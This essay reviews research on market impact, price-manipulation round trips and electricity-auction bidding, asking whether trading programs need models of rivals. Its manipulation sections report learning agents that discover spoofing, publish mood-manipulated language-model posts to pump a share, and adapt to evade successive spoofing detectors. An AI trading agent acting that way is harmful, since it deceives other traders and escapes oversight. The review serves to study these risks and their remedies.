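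Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, report that there are many theories of what causes the square-root law but no consensus. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the law from prices moving like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this typical distance isn't the average movement, which is zero because a random walk goes up as often as down. A large purchase, however, raises the price on average. A trader can use the law without knowing its cause, but will find it hard to say what would make it fail.

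### The market maker's inference

The main rival account does explain what would change the curve. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), prices respond to orders because orders may contain information. One trader, the insider, knows what a share is really worth. Others, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total. A large total suggests that the insider is buying, so they raise the price.

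Let *v* be the standard deviation of the share's true value around the market's estimate, and *u* the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. Kyle shows that the price rises by a fixed amount for each share ordered, and that this slope is

λ = *v* / (2*u*).

If *v* is $2 and *u* is 10,000 shares, the slope is $1 for every 10,000 shares. An insider who knows that a $50 share is worth $52 should buy 10,000 shares. On average, this order raises the price to $51 and earns $10,000 at the noise traders' expense. The insider needs only the slope to calculate the order, and doesn't have to know that market makers exist.

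But the slope depends on what market makers expect the insider to do. Jiang (2025), in *Module 1*, a set of lecture slides, gives the slope for any level of aggressiveness *b*, the number of shares the insider buys for each dollar of undervaluation:

λ = *bv*² / (*b*²*v*² + *u*²).

In the example, the insider's best *b* is 5,000. If it trades 10 per cent more aggressively and market makers learn of this, the slope falls by less than half of one per cent. If it doubles or halves its aggressiveness, the slope falls by 20 per cent. So the slope depends on how the insider trades, as the Lucas critique would suggest, but moderate changes in aggressiveness hardly affect it.

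A change in what the insider knows has a much larger effect. Suppose the insider buys better data, so that *v* becomes $4, and market makers find out. The slope doubles to $2 for every 10,000 shares. The next time shares are $4 too cheap, an insider still using the old slope would buy 20,000. This would raise the price by the full $4, so the insider would earn nothing. With the correct slope, it would buy 10,000 and earn $20,000. It could learn the new slope by refitting, but only after some trades that earn nothing.

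The scrambling test is consistent with Kyle's model. The market makers in his model can't tell the insider's order from anyone else's, so an order of a given size has the same average effect whoever sends it, and shuffling the traders' codes would leave his slope unchanged too. The test can't show how the curve would respond if the market came to contain more informed traders, because the shuffled orders all come from the same market.

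The shape of the curve is better evidence against Kyle's model, which predicts a straight line. Still, Maitrier and colleagues cite a later model by Saddier and Marsili in which market makers' guesses about informed traders produce a square root. Kyle's formula also resembles the square-root law. His slope rises with uncertainty about the share's value and falls with the amount of noise trading, and in the square-root law, price impact rises with volatility and falls with volume. A program that updates volatility and volume every day may therefore adjust to some of the changes Kyle describes without representing anyone's beliefs.

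### Hiding from an arbitrageur

Kyle's market makers try to guess what a share is worth, but other traders try to guess how much the seller has left to sell. If a fund sells equal amounts every minute of the day, a trader who notices the pattern in the morning can sell borrowed shares immediately and buy them back more cheaply in the evening. The trader's sales push the price down further while the fund is still selling.

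*Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur* (Moallemi, Park and Van Roy, 2008) models the sale of a large block as a game between a seller and an arbitrageur. The seller must sell the whole block within a fixed number of periods, and each share sold permanently lowers the price by a fixed amount. The arbitrageur sees only the price changes, which also contain random noise. It uses them to estimate how many shares the seller has left, and trades on that estimate. The paper computes strategies in which each side responds as well as it can to the other.

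The result depends on relative volume, which is the arbitrageur's uncertainty about the size of the block divided by the typical amount of noise trading in one period. If that uncertainty is 100,000 shares and noise trading is 1,000,000 shares, relative volume is 0.1. The arbitrageur can't tell the seller's trades from the noise, so the seller can sell equal slices as if the arbitrageur weren't there. If noise trading is only 10,000 shares, relative volume is 10 and early sales reveal the size of the block. The seller then does best to wait and sell almost everything in the last two periods, because by then the arbitrageur has to close its own position and can't use what it learns.

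Moallemi and colleagues express each strategy's cost as a percentage of the cost of selling the whole block at once. With 20 periods and no arbitrageur, selling in equal slices costs 52.5 per cent. Waiting to sell until the last two periods costs 75 per cent, whether or not an arbitrageur is present. At high relative volume, the best strategy also costs close to 75 per cent, while equal slices against an arbitrageur cost up to twice as much, which is more than selling the whole block at once.

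A seller can avoid most of this loss without tracking the arbitrageur's beliefs from period to period. Moallemi and colleagues also tried the simpler rule of selling at a constant rate but starting later, at a time chosen to suit the relative volume. They calculated the best starting time from a model of the arbitrageur, but a desk that sells many blocks could look for it by trying different times and recording the costs. The full strategy still did better, by close to 20 per cent at intermediate relative volumes. They note that practitioners consider even 0.01 per cent significant.

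To earn that last 20 per cent, the seller has to keep estimating what the arbitrageur believes. The seller trades faster when random price moves have led the arbitrageur to a good estimate of the seller's position, and slower when they have misled it. A program that follows this strategy has an explicit model of another agent and profits from that agent's mistakes. The worry about manipulation applies here in a mild form, since the program can influence the arbitrageur's belief only through its own trades.

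These savings are computed under assumptions that favour a seller who models the arbitrageur. There is only one arbitrageur, both sides know when the sale begins and ends, and the seller can work out the arbitrageur's beliefs exactly. In the Tokyo data, being noticed may sometimes help. Impact levels off after about 50 slices, and Maitrier and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that other traders detect a very large buyer and come forward to sell to it.

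But traders in the Tokyo data also took care to hide their orders. The average wait between slices rises from about 25 seconds for the smallest orders to 150 seconds for orders of one per cent of the daily volume, which Maitrier and colleagues attribute to fear of detection. The square-root law therefore describes a market in which large traders already disguise their orders. A program that used the law to justify selling in a predictable pattern would be relying on data from traders who avoided such patterns.

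### Do other investors' curves shift?

The prices a fund gets also depend on how strongly other investors respond to a bargain, and this response may change when their competitors change strategy. Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche measured this in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (2025), using the portfolios of American institutional investors. The same investor faces different competitors in each stock it holds, so they could separate its own habits from its response to competitors by comparing its behaviour across stocks.

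They found that when the average elasticity of demand for a stock rises by 1, an individual investor lowers its own by about 3. They count elasticities as positive numbers, so this means investors respond less to price when others respond more, and vice versa.

The main application is the growth of passive funds, which hold a fixed share of the market and ignore prices. Suppose a fraction *a* of investors is active, each with an elasticity of *k* − 3*E*, where *E* is the market average and *k* is a constant. Passive investors have an elasticity of zero, so *E* = *a*(*k* − 3*E*), which gives

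*E* = *ak* / (1 + 3*a*).

If two-thirds of investors are active, a one per cent fall in their number lowers *E* by only a third of one per cent, because those who remain become more responsive. Haddad and colleagues estimate about the same fraction from their full model. Active investing fell by 32 per cent over 20 years, and they calculate that this made demand for individual stocks 11 per cent less elastic. Someone forecasting this change would have predicted a 32 per cent fall in elasticity if they held everyone else's elasticity fixed, or no change if they took the common view that competitors immediately fill any gap.

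If elasticity falls by 11 per cent, a fund's sale of a given block moves the price about 12 per cent further. When that fall is spread over two decades, the weekly change is far smaller than the weekly drift in Vasaikar's estimates for Apple, and ordinary refitting would keep up with it. A sudden change, such as a regulation that forces many funds to alter their trading at once, would leave less time to refit. Even then, the forecast may not require a model of anyone's reasoning. The coefficient of 3 is a fitted reaction, like the line that coffee shop A fitted to its rival's prices. Haddad and colleagues show that this coefficient is compatible with several explanations, including the cost of gathering information and the limits that clients place on fund managers, and their calculation doesn't depend on which one is right.

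## A learning program that finds price manipulation

A program that sells a block of shares using Almgren and Chriss's straight-line impact function gains nothing by buying any back along the way. With a curved impact function, it may calculate that it can make money by buying and then selling the same shares, even without information about the company or other traders. The profit would come entirely from the way its own orders move the price.

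In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) define a round trip as a series of trades that add up to zero, so a trader who starts with no shares ends with none. They call a round trip with a positive expected profit a price manipulation, and later writers also call it dynamic arbitrage. The profit is positive only on average, because the price can move for reasons other than the trader's own trades while the trader holds the shares.

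### A round trip in six periods

Suppose a share costs $100, and a program buys one share in each of four periods and then sells two in each of the next two. A one-share order permanently moves the price by $1. Each share the program trades in a period also worsens the price it gets by 50 cents, but only for that period.

The four purchases cost $100.50, $101.50, $102.50 and $103.50, or $408 in all, and leave the price at $104. If permanent impact is linear, at $1 per share, the program sells two shares at $103 each, which pushes the price down to $102, and then two more at $101 each. It receives $408, so its profit is zero.

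Now suppose that permanent impact follows the square root of the order size, so that a two-share order moves the price by only $1.41. The purchases still cost $408, and two shares still sell at $103 each. But the price then falls only to $102.59, and the last two shares sell at $101.59 each. The program receives $409.17 and makes a profit of $1.17.

Four small purchases raised the price by $4, while two larger sales of the same total number of shares lowered it by only $2.83. The program sold its last shares at a price that its own buying had inflated, at the expense of whoever bought them. The price ended $1.17 above where it started, although nobody had learned anything new about the company. The strategy works equally well in reverse, with small sales of borrowed shares followed by large purchases.

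Gatheral (2008) shows in *No Arbitrage and Market Impact* that when impact is permanent and trading has no other cost, such profits are impossible only if impact is proportional to order size. Huberman and Stanzl prove a similar result for trading in separate periods. They show that with linear impact, no round trip can profit if the trader pays at least half of the price change that each order causes. The 50 cents in the example is exactly half, so the linear round trip breaks even.

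Real impact fades, which relaxes Gatheral's condition. If impact grows with the speed of trading raised to a power δ and fades with time raised to a power γ, buying slowly and selling fast is profitable unless γ + δ is at least 1. For single slices of an order in the Tokyo data, both exponents are about one half, so real markets seem to be at this limit.

Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, found an exception to the linear rule. In his model, impact depends on how many shares the trader has already bought, and each further share moves the price less. With a square-root curve, buying four shares might raise the price from $100 to $102. Selling them moves the price back down the same curve to $100, however the trader divides the sales, so the round trip earns nothing. This requires the count of shares bought to carry over from the purchases to the sales. If the count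 restarts with every order, as in the six-period example, the round trip is profitable again.

### Learning from 500 practice sessions

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether a program can find such round trips from limited data. The simulated market has one stock and 21 trading periods. An order of *v* shares moves the price permanently by 0.0001 × *v*^0.1 and worsens the program's own price by 0.0003 × *v*. The price also moves at random in every period. The program may trade up to 15 shares per period and must end with no shares.

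The experiment compared two methods. The first is a curve-fitting program that is given the correct equations and has to estimate only the exponent and the two coefficients. It estimates them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each executed in equal slices, and an optimizer then computes the round trip that would earn the most if the estimates were right. The second is a learning program that is given no equations. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earned more. Its only inputs are the time, the price and its own holdings, and it trains for 500 sessions.

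The researchers then ran each method's strategy in 1,000 new sessions. They repeated the curve-fitting procedure 100 times, because its results depended heavily on which orders happened to be in the data. They also tested an optimizer that knew the true numbers. If the share price is in dollars, the average profits in hundredths of a cent were:

| Method | Low volatility | Intermediate volatility | High volatility |
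|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer with the true numbers | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Curve fitted to 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Curve fitted to 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learning program, 500 sessions | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At low volatility, the curve fitted to 5,000 orders earned more than the learning program, but it used ten times as much data. The curve fitted to 500 orders lost money. At intermediate volatility, the learning program's profit was still statistically significant. The curve fitted to 5,000 orders earned almost nothing, and only 5 of its 100 repetitions gave a result distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance would produce. At high volatility, no method made a significant profit, not even the optimizer given the true numbers, and the fitted curves lost heavily.

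The researchers took only one of the three settings, high volatility, from a real share, Microsoft in April 2018. The simulated market is easier to exploit than a real one. With an exponent of 0.1, an order ten times as large moves the price only 26 per cent further, whereas under the square-root law it would move the price more than three times as far. The impact of a simulated order also never fades.

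The reward also encouraged the program to buy, because it credited every purchase with the price times the number of shares. The program learned to buy in each of the first 20 periods and sold everything in the last, when the rules forced it to. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that part of the reward, the program learned to sell first instead. It mainly had to discover for itself how gently to trade, and its orders did shrink during training. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn to profit from a manipulable market without a model of anyone in it, but it is weaker evidence that a program would find manipulation unprompted.

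### A real weakness or a bad fit

When an optimizer reports a profitable round trip, the market may have a weakness, or the fitted curve may be wrong. If the curve is wrong, the program loses money by trading on the error. If impact in the six-period example is linear but the program has fitted a square-root curve, it predicts a profit of $1.17 on every round trip but earns nothing, even before fees.

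Trading on the curves fitted to 500 orders lost money even though the simulated market had a weakness, most likely because the curves underestimated the temporary cost. At low volatility, the average estimate was a third of the true value. A program that underestimates the cost of trading trades too much, as the copper planner did. The learning program avoided this because it learned the cost of large orders directly from its practice sessions.

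In *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014) give an example where the error is in the curve itself. They used an optimizer to plan the purchase of a block equal to a tenth of the market's volume, using a fading-impact curve that satisfies Gatheral's condition (δ = 0.55 and γ = 0.45). Buying in equal slices would cost 0.0331 in their units. The optimizer found a plan with short bursts of buying between long stretches of slow selling. Its cost was −0.0029, so the buyer would be paid to take the shares. They concluded that the model was misspecified and that Gatheral's condition is necessary but not sufficient.

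Huberman and Stanzl had raised the same doubt about published estimates of curved permanent impact. If those curves were right, anyone could manipulate the market, but the researchers who estimated them may have wrongly treated impact as constant over time or mistaken temporary effects for permanent ones. There is some direct evidence that real markets can't be manipulated this way. *Feedback and efficiency in limit order markets* (2007) tested stocks on the Paris exchange for profits from chains of consecutive orders, and found that no stock's impact curve allowed such profits once the gap between buying and selling prices was included.

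A trading firm could try a few small round trips to see whether they are profitable, but finding out might take a long time. At Microsoft's volatility, 1,000 sessions were too few to confirm the profit of an optimizer that knew the true numbers. During the test, the program would move prices, and other people would trade at those prices whether or not the program made money.

### Remedies that need no model of other traders

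One remedy is to require permanent impact to be linear in order size. This makes the program less accurate, because a line fitted to small orders overstates the impact of large ones. Guéant's form avoids this loss of accuracy, provided that the count of shares carries over from one order to the next.

Price impact that is linear in order size can still allow manipulation if the slope changes during the day. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, a share costs $10, each share bought raises the price by $1 in the first two periods, and orders have no effect in the third. A trader can buy one share at $11 and another at $12, then sell both at $12 for a profit of $1. Palmari, Lillo and Eisler (2024), in *Optimal execution in a time-varying environment*, estimate that the impact of trading Microsoft shares varied considerably within the day in June 2021. They derive a check on the fitted numbers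 that rules out mixing purchases into a sale. Broadly, permanent impact must not fall too fast compared with the temporary cost. A program that trades shares in many companies needs a further check, because buying one company's shares can move the price of another's. Schneider and Lillo (2016), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, derive limits on these effects that can be tested on data.

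Curato and colleagues made very fast trading more expensive in the model, which is realistic because a big enough order exhausts the waiting sellers. A weak version of this correction still left a negative cost. A stronger version removed the negative cost but raised the predicted cost of buying in equal slices by about 16 per cent. Including the gap between buying and selling prices also made the total cost positive, although the optimizer still sold a little while buying.

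A firm could also forbid round trips. When Curato and colleagues barred their optimizer from selling during a purchase, the predicted cost rose from −0.0029 to 0.0212, still 36 per cent below the cost of equal slices. Much of the saving lost to the ban was probably never real. The rule is cheap and effective for a fund that only wants to buy or sell a block, but a market maker couldn't use it, because its business is buying and selling the same shares.

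Limits on order size are less effective than one might expect. Halving every trade in the six-period example lowers the profit only from $1.17 to $1.04, because small orders have a disproportionately large effect on a square-root curve. A limit does cap the losses from a bad fit, but it also makes an honest fund take longer to sell a large block, which increases the risk that the price will fall before the fund finishes.

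### Spoofing and false posts

Unlike the round trips above, which exploit the shape of a curve, some manipulations exploit how particular traders interpret what they see. Simulations suggest that a program can find these manipulations without a model of those traders.

Spoofing means placing orders the trader intends to cancel, to create a false impression of demand or supply. A spoofer might buy some shares, place large orders to buy more at slightly below the current price, wait for others to bid the price up, then sell and cancel. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a market with 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the waiting orders. A hand-written spoofing program made money at the expense of the fast traders. The other 1,000 traders gained a little, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

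Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a simple learning program. Its inputs were only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had open orders, and its actions included buying, selling, placing a lower bid and cancelling. The program learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy, even though it did not represent the fast traders.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a learning program chose both how many shares to trade and the mood of a social media post, on a scale from −1 to 1. A small language model wrote the post in that mood, and another simulated trader read the posts and bought when they were cheerful. The learning program increased its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts, much as in a pump-and-dump scheme, where someone talks up a share before selling it. It saw only market data and its own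 position, and it had no model of the other trader.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes similar work by Shearer and colleagues, in which a profit-maximizing program learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a simulation by Mizuta in which a program found a pump-and-dump pattern by trading against trend-followers. By contrast, the modellers in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) supplied spoofing as an option, and the program learned only when to use it.

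None of these studies ran the same program with and without a model of the other traders, so they can't show how much a model would add. A model would probably make real manipulation more effective. The simulated victims in Byrd's two studies keep being fooled by the same trick, but real traders would grow suspicious. A program that could predict their suspicion could change tactics in time. It could also plan a deception that nobody had tried before, which a program without a model could find only by trial and error.

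But a model of other traders could also prevent some harm. A program could use it to predict when a profit forecast by its impact curve will vanish because others have noticed the pattern. The program could also detect when a profit depends on deceiving someone, which an impact curve can't show. American law defines spoofing by intent, and Byrd points out that a program that learns to spoof by accident may not be breaking the law.

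Byrd's own remedy needs no such model. He trained a detector on labelled sequences of orders and used it either to reduce the program's reward or to make suspicious actions less likely. The program stayed profitable, though it earned less than it would have by spoofing. But a detector learns only the tactics in its examples. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer adapted to evade successive detectors, though its spoofing became less effective.

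Limiting a program's actions is more reliable than limiting its information. A program that can't cancel orders can't spoof, and one that can't post messages can't talk up a share. A ban on posting wouldn't hinder a fund selling a block, but a ban on cancelling would, because honest traders also cancel orders when the news changes.

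## Bidding in the Texas electricity market

A model of rivals should be more useful to a firm in an auction with a few large sellers than to a fund that sells shares to anonymous buyers. Texas is an unusually good place to test this because economists have data on both the generators' bids and the cost of running their power plants. They can calculate what each firm should have bid and compare that with its actual bid.

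### How the auction works

Texas opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 2001. Generators sell most of their power through forward contracts, which fix a price and a quantity in advance. The day before delivery, each generator tells the grid operator, ERCOT, how much it plans to produce in each hour. Actual demand differs from these plans, for example when the day is hotter than forecast, and ERCOT makes up the difference in a balancing auction. In the market's early years, this auction handled 2 to 5 per cent of the state's electricity.

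*Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) describes the market's rules. For each hour, a generator submitted a supply schedule, a list of up to 40 prices and quantities showing how far it would raise or lower its output at each price. ERCOT added up the schedules and found the price at which they supplied the amount it needed. It paid that price for all the extra power, and generators that cut their output bought power at the same price to meet their contracts. Almost no customers saw the hourly price, so the amount ERCOT needed didn't depend on it.

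### From residual demand to a bid

Suppose ERCOT needs 1,000 megawatts (MW) of extra power for an hour. A generator's rivals together offer 20 MW for each dollar of the price, so they supply 600 MW at $30 and 620 MW at $31. At a price of *p* dollars, the generator's residual demand is 1,000 − 20*p* MW. The generator can produce extra power for $20 per megawatt-hour, and its contracts oblige it to deliver 100 MW more than it has scheduled. A higher auction price earns it nothing more on those 100 MW, because its customers pay the contract price.

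If the generator raises the price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more on each megawatt it sells beyond the first 100. It also loses 20 MW of sales, each with a margin of *p* − 20. Let *S* be the amount it supplies. The gain and the loss balance when *S* − 100 = 20(*p* − 20), or

*S* = 100 + 20(*p* − 20).

Together with the residual demand curve, this gives a price of $32.50 and sales of 350 MW.

The formula for *S* doesn't include ERCOT's demand of 1,000 MW, so the same schedule is right for every level of demand, and the generator can submit it before it knows how much power ERCOT will need. If ERCOT needs only 400 MW, for example, the schedule leads to a price of $17.50 and sales of 50 MW. The generator then has to buy the other 50 MW it owes its customers, so it gains from a price below its own cost. The generator only needs to know one thing about its rivals, which is that their combined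 supply rises by 20 MW for each dollar the price rises.

Even this number doesn't have to be exact. A generator that believed it was 10 would push the price up to $36.67 and sell 267 MW. It would still make 89 per cent of the largest possible gain over supplying only its contracted 100 MW.

The rivals have secret contracts too. In the formula, a different contract position moves a firm's whole schedule left or right without changing its slope. Hortaçsu and Puller prove that if all firms' schedules work this way, a firm that saw its rivals' bids would have no reason to change its own. In their data, the condition holds approximately, though not for every firm.

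### Two ways to find the slope

One way a trader can estimate how rivals' supply responds to price is to work out their bids from their aims. Traders in Texas can estimate rivals' costs because the power plants use similar technology and fuel prices are public. A company called Genscape also sold readings from sensors near power lines that showed how much rivals' large plants were producing. With the costs and a rough idea of rivals' contracts, a trader can calculate what each rival should bid, given that each is making the same calculation about the others.

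The solution to this kind of problem is a supply function equilibrium, in which each firm's schedule is a best response to the other firms' schedules at every level of demand. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) describes it as the standard framework for such auctions. The basic version assumes firms know one another's contracts, and Hortaçsu and Puller extend it to secret contracts.

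The other way is to reuse a recent curve. ERCOT published the combined schedule of all bidders two days after each auction. A firm could subtract its own bid from this schedule to see how much its rivals had offered at each price, without knowing who had offered what. Hortaçsu and Puller consider this method perhaps the more plausible of the two.

### Bidding with a three-day-old curve

Hortaçsu and Puller tested the second method on auctions for 6:00 to 6:15 p.m. on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003, leaving out hours when power lines between regions were congested. For each firm, they calculated the best bid schedule assuming that its rivals would repeat their combined bids from three days earlier. They then calculated what the firm would have earned with that schedule against the rivals' real bids.

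Using the three-day-old curve, the average firm would have earned $1,193 an hour more than by staying out of the auction. With perfect knowledge of its rivals' bids, it would have earned $1,204 more. A better forecast of those bids, even one based on a detailed model of each rival's reasoning, could therefore have added at most $11 an hour, or about 1 per cent. The maximum gain was somewhat larger for the two largest firms, at 1.5 per cent for Reliant and 3.3 per cent for TXU.

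Actual bidders did much worse. The table gives average gains over staying out, in dollars an hour, for five of the 35 firms.

| Firm | Perfect hindsight | Three-day-old curve | Actual bids | Share of potential captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 4,268 | 3,422 | 79% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 3,056 | 1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | 2,214 | 2,168 | 820 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | 488 | 488 | 221 | 45% |
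| Guadalupe | 2,380 | 2,356 | 140 | 6% |

Of the 35 firms, 22 captured 17 per cent or less of their potential profit, and two of those would have done better by staying out.

Most of these firms asked too much for their power. In one auction, Guadalupe could change its output at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour, but it offered no extra power below $33 and no cuts until the price fell to $11. Bids like these keep a firm almost entirely out of the auction. Hortaçsu and Puller suggest that bidding better wasn't worth the cost for small firms. One market participant estimated that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. Several bidders said they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done. On average, the share of potential profit that firms earned rose by only about 10 percentage points a year.

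A program could have removed much of this obstacle. Hortaçsu and Puller describe the three-day rule as unsophisticated and simple to add to a generator's trading software. Using it would probably also have made electricity cheaper to produce, because high bids left cheap plants idle while more expensive ones ran. They estimate that production in the auction cost 27 per cent more than necessary. They attribute a fifth of this excess to the market power of six relatively capable bidders and the rest to the other firms' overpriced bids. The estimate is based on only 62 auctions, mostly from the market's first six months.

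The same rule would still let a large firm use its market power, as the generator in the example does when it charges $32.50 for power that costs it $20.

### How far ahead each firm thinks

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, tried to explain why some Texas firms bid so much better than others. They used the cognitive hierarchy model that Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player assumes that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 reasons correctly from its beliefs, but wrongly believes that all the others think fewer steps ahead.

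In the Texas version, a level-0 firm supplies exactly what its contracts require, whatever the price. To see how the higher levels bid, suppose there are two identical large generators and some small firms that together offer 10 MW more for each dollar the price rises. Each large generator's cost per megawatt-hour rises by 5 cents with every megawatt it adds.

If one generator believes the other is at level 0, it expects only the small firms to respond to the price. Its best markup then grows by 10 cents with each megawatt. With the 5 cents of extra cost, it wants 15 cents more for each additional megawatt, so it offers 6.7 MW per dollar. A generator that expects its rival to bid this way expects the rival and the small firms together to respond by 16.7 MW per dollar, so it offers 9.1. The next level offers 9.8, and further levels approach 10, which is the supply function equilibrium. Firms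 at higher levels offer more power because they expect more competition. This simplifies the model slightly, because a real level-2 player expects a mixture of lower levels.

Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted the model to 12 firms in 99 weekday evening auctions between August 2002 and January 2003. They could do this only because they knew the firms' costs, since otherwise a high bid might reflect either high costs or poor strategy. Larger firms had higher estimated levels. The smallest had about a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being at level 1. Estimated levels were also higher for firms whose traders had degrees in economics, business or finance, though the researchers had to identify many traders from sources such as LinkedIn.

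They then simulated the market with the less strategic firms raised to the level of the median firm. In their introduction, they report an efficiency gain of 9 to 16 per cent. In their detailed results, raising the six smallest firms to the median cuts production costs by 7 per cent when ERCOT needs extra power and by 18 per cent when it has too much.

In the simulated mergers, the larger firm takes over the bidding. When ERCOT needs extra power, a merger of the largest and smallest firms lowers production costs by 2.6 per cent, because a better bidder now controls the small firm's plants. A merger of the two largest raises costs by 18 per cent, because the extra market power outweighs any improvement in bidding.

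### The nuclear outage

In October 2002 a large nuclear generator shut down for about two months, removing roughly 2,300 MW from the market. More expensive plants had to replace it, and in that range of supply, costs rise faster with each additional megawatt. A higher price would therefore draw less extra supply from a firm's rivals, so the firm's best response was to offer fewer additional megawatts for each dollar increase in price.

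Hortaçsu and colleagues compared the three largest firms, which their model ranks as the most strategic, with the three smallest. The largest offered an average of 73 MW per dollar before the outage and about 26 during it. Adjusting for changes in the firms' own costs and for lasting differences between firms reduces the drop to 19 MW per dollar. The smallest firms offered just over 1 MW per dollar throughout, although they responded to changes in their own costs.

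The researchers also refitted the hierarchy model without the outage data and used it to predict each firm's profits during the outage. It explained 56 per cent of the variation in actual profits, compared with 25 per cent for a model in which every firm best-responds to its rivals' actual bids.

These results may show that modelling rivals helps when conditions change, because a trader who knows its rivals' costs can adjust before ERCOT publishes a new curve.

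But a curve refitted every few days would soon reflect the outage. Suppose the outage halved the rivals' response in the first example from 20 MW per dollar to 10, and the generator went on using 20 for three days until it got the new curve. It would lose 11 per cent of its gain on each of those days, but only about 0.6 per cent over the 57 days of the outage. The comparison of large and small firms can't show which method the large firms used, because it averages their bids over the whole outage, and a firm that simply copied the latest published curve would also have passed the test.

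The delay matters more for changes that last less than three days, such as an afternoon breakdown at a plant, because they end before the program can refit its curve. The program could instead reuse the curve from an earlier day when a similar set of plants was running. This requires data on power plants but no model of anyone's reasoning.

The hierarchy model's accurate predictions also count against a simple version of the first method. A trader who assumed that all rivals maximised their profit would have expected far more supply than the small firms offered. The published curve already included these firms' mistakes, but an explicit model of the rivals would have had to represent their limitations as well as their aims. Each firm's errors were very persistent, so the trader could also have predicted that it would bid much as it had the week before. Hortaçsu and colleagues compared their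 model only with best-response bidding, so it is unclear how much their model would improve on this simpler forecast.

### If every bidder uses yesterday's curve

The $1,193 is what one firm could have earned if all the others had kept bidding as they did. If every firm adopted the same rule, the curve would shift, which is the problem the Lucas critique describes.

In the example with two large generators, offers reach the supply function equilibrium within a few rounds if each generator bids the best response to the last published curve. If both start at level 0, their offers go from 0 to 6.7, 9.1 and 9.8 MW per dollar. These are the same steps as in the hierarchy, although neither generator is thinking about the other. If both start by offering far too much, say 40 MW per dollar, their next offers are 14.3, 11.0 and 10.2. Other markets may not settle like this, especially if sellers who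 learn at the same time leave one another's prices out of their curves.

Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018), in *Just Starting Out*, followed a new British market for frequency response, the service of adjusting a plant's output within seconds to keep the grid stable. Generators had no past bids to copy because they had provided the service at a fixed price until November 2005. Since then, each has set its own price every month. The average price rose from £3.10 per megawatt-hour to £7.20 by February 2007, fell to £4.80 by May 2009, and then stayed between £4.30 and £5.10. These later prices are consistent with a Nash equilibrium, but the market took about three and a half years to reach them.

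A 2016 working version tested which model best predicted the firms' bids. While prices were falling, the best models assumed that firms responded mainly to their rivals' recent bids and kept re-estimating the grid operator's price sensitivity. The average squared error was 1.21 when firms were assumed to respond only to the previous month's bids, compared with 1.36 for Nash equilibrium with known demand. Giving old bids as much weight as new ones raised the error to 1.43. Once prices had settled, the learning and equilibrium models did about equally well.

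Inattention is one reason the market took so much longer to settle than the two generators in the example. Seven of the ten largest firms changed their bids in fewer than a third of the months. This cost them little, because their profit curves were flat near the top. Most of the ten bid 14 to 24 per cent away from the best bid in hindsight, but lost 0.5 to 8 per cent in profit.

None of these models explains the first phase, when firms were experimenting, or a later move by Drax, the largest seller. At the end of 2007, Drax raised its bid for two months, then lowered it again when none of its rivals followed. Doraszelski and colleagues believe that Drax was trying to establish tacit collusion. A firm that always best-responds to last month's bids would not try this, because it treats its rivals' prices as fixed and so expects only to lose sales.

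### Batteries that move the price

Large batteries are a newer kind of price-maker. They raise the price of electricity when they charge and lower it when they discharge. Suppose power costs $40 per megawatt-hour at noon and $140 in the evening. Each megawatt-hour that a battery buys at noon raises the price by 10 cents, and each one it sells in the evening lowers the price by 10 cents. If it moves *q* megawatt-hours and loses none in storage, it earns

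(100 − 0.2*q*) × *q*.

This is highest at 250, which leaves a price gap of $50. Moving 500 would have closed the gap, so the battery evens out prices only half as much as it could.

According to Columbia Business School, Anunrojwong, Balseiro, Besbes and Xu found similar behaviour in a model of electricity markets. In the model, privately owned batteries lowered total costs compared with having no storage, but their owners also delayed or withheld power to profit from high prices. A commentary in RenewEconomy argues that batteries are becoming a favoured tool for exercising market power in Australia.

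Two recent methods for running such batteries use curves alone. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) starts with price data from New York City and assumes that the price shifts in proportion to the amount charged or discharged, or to its cube. *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves* (2026) forecasts the market's whole supply curve for each hour of the next day and uses it to decide when a large battery should charge. The Texas rule is similar but uses an old curve instead of a forecast. *Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (2025) instead treats the owners' bidding as a game.

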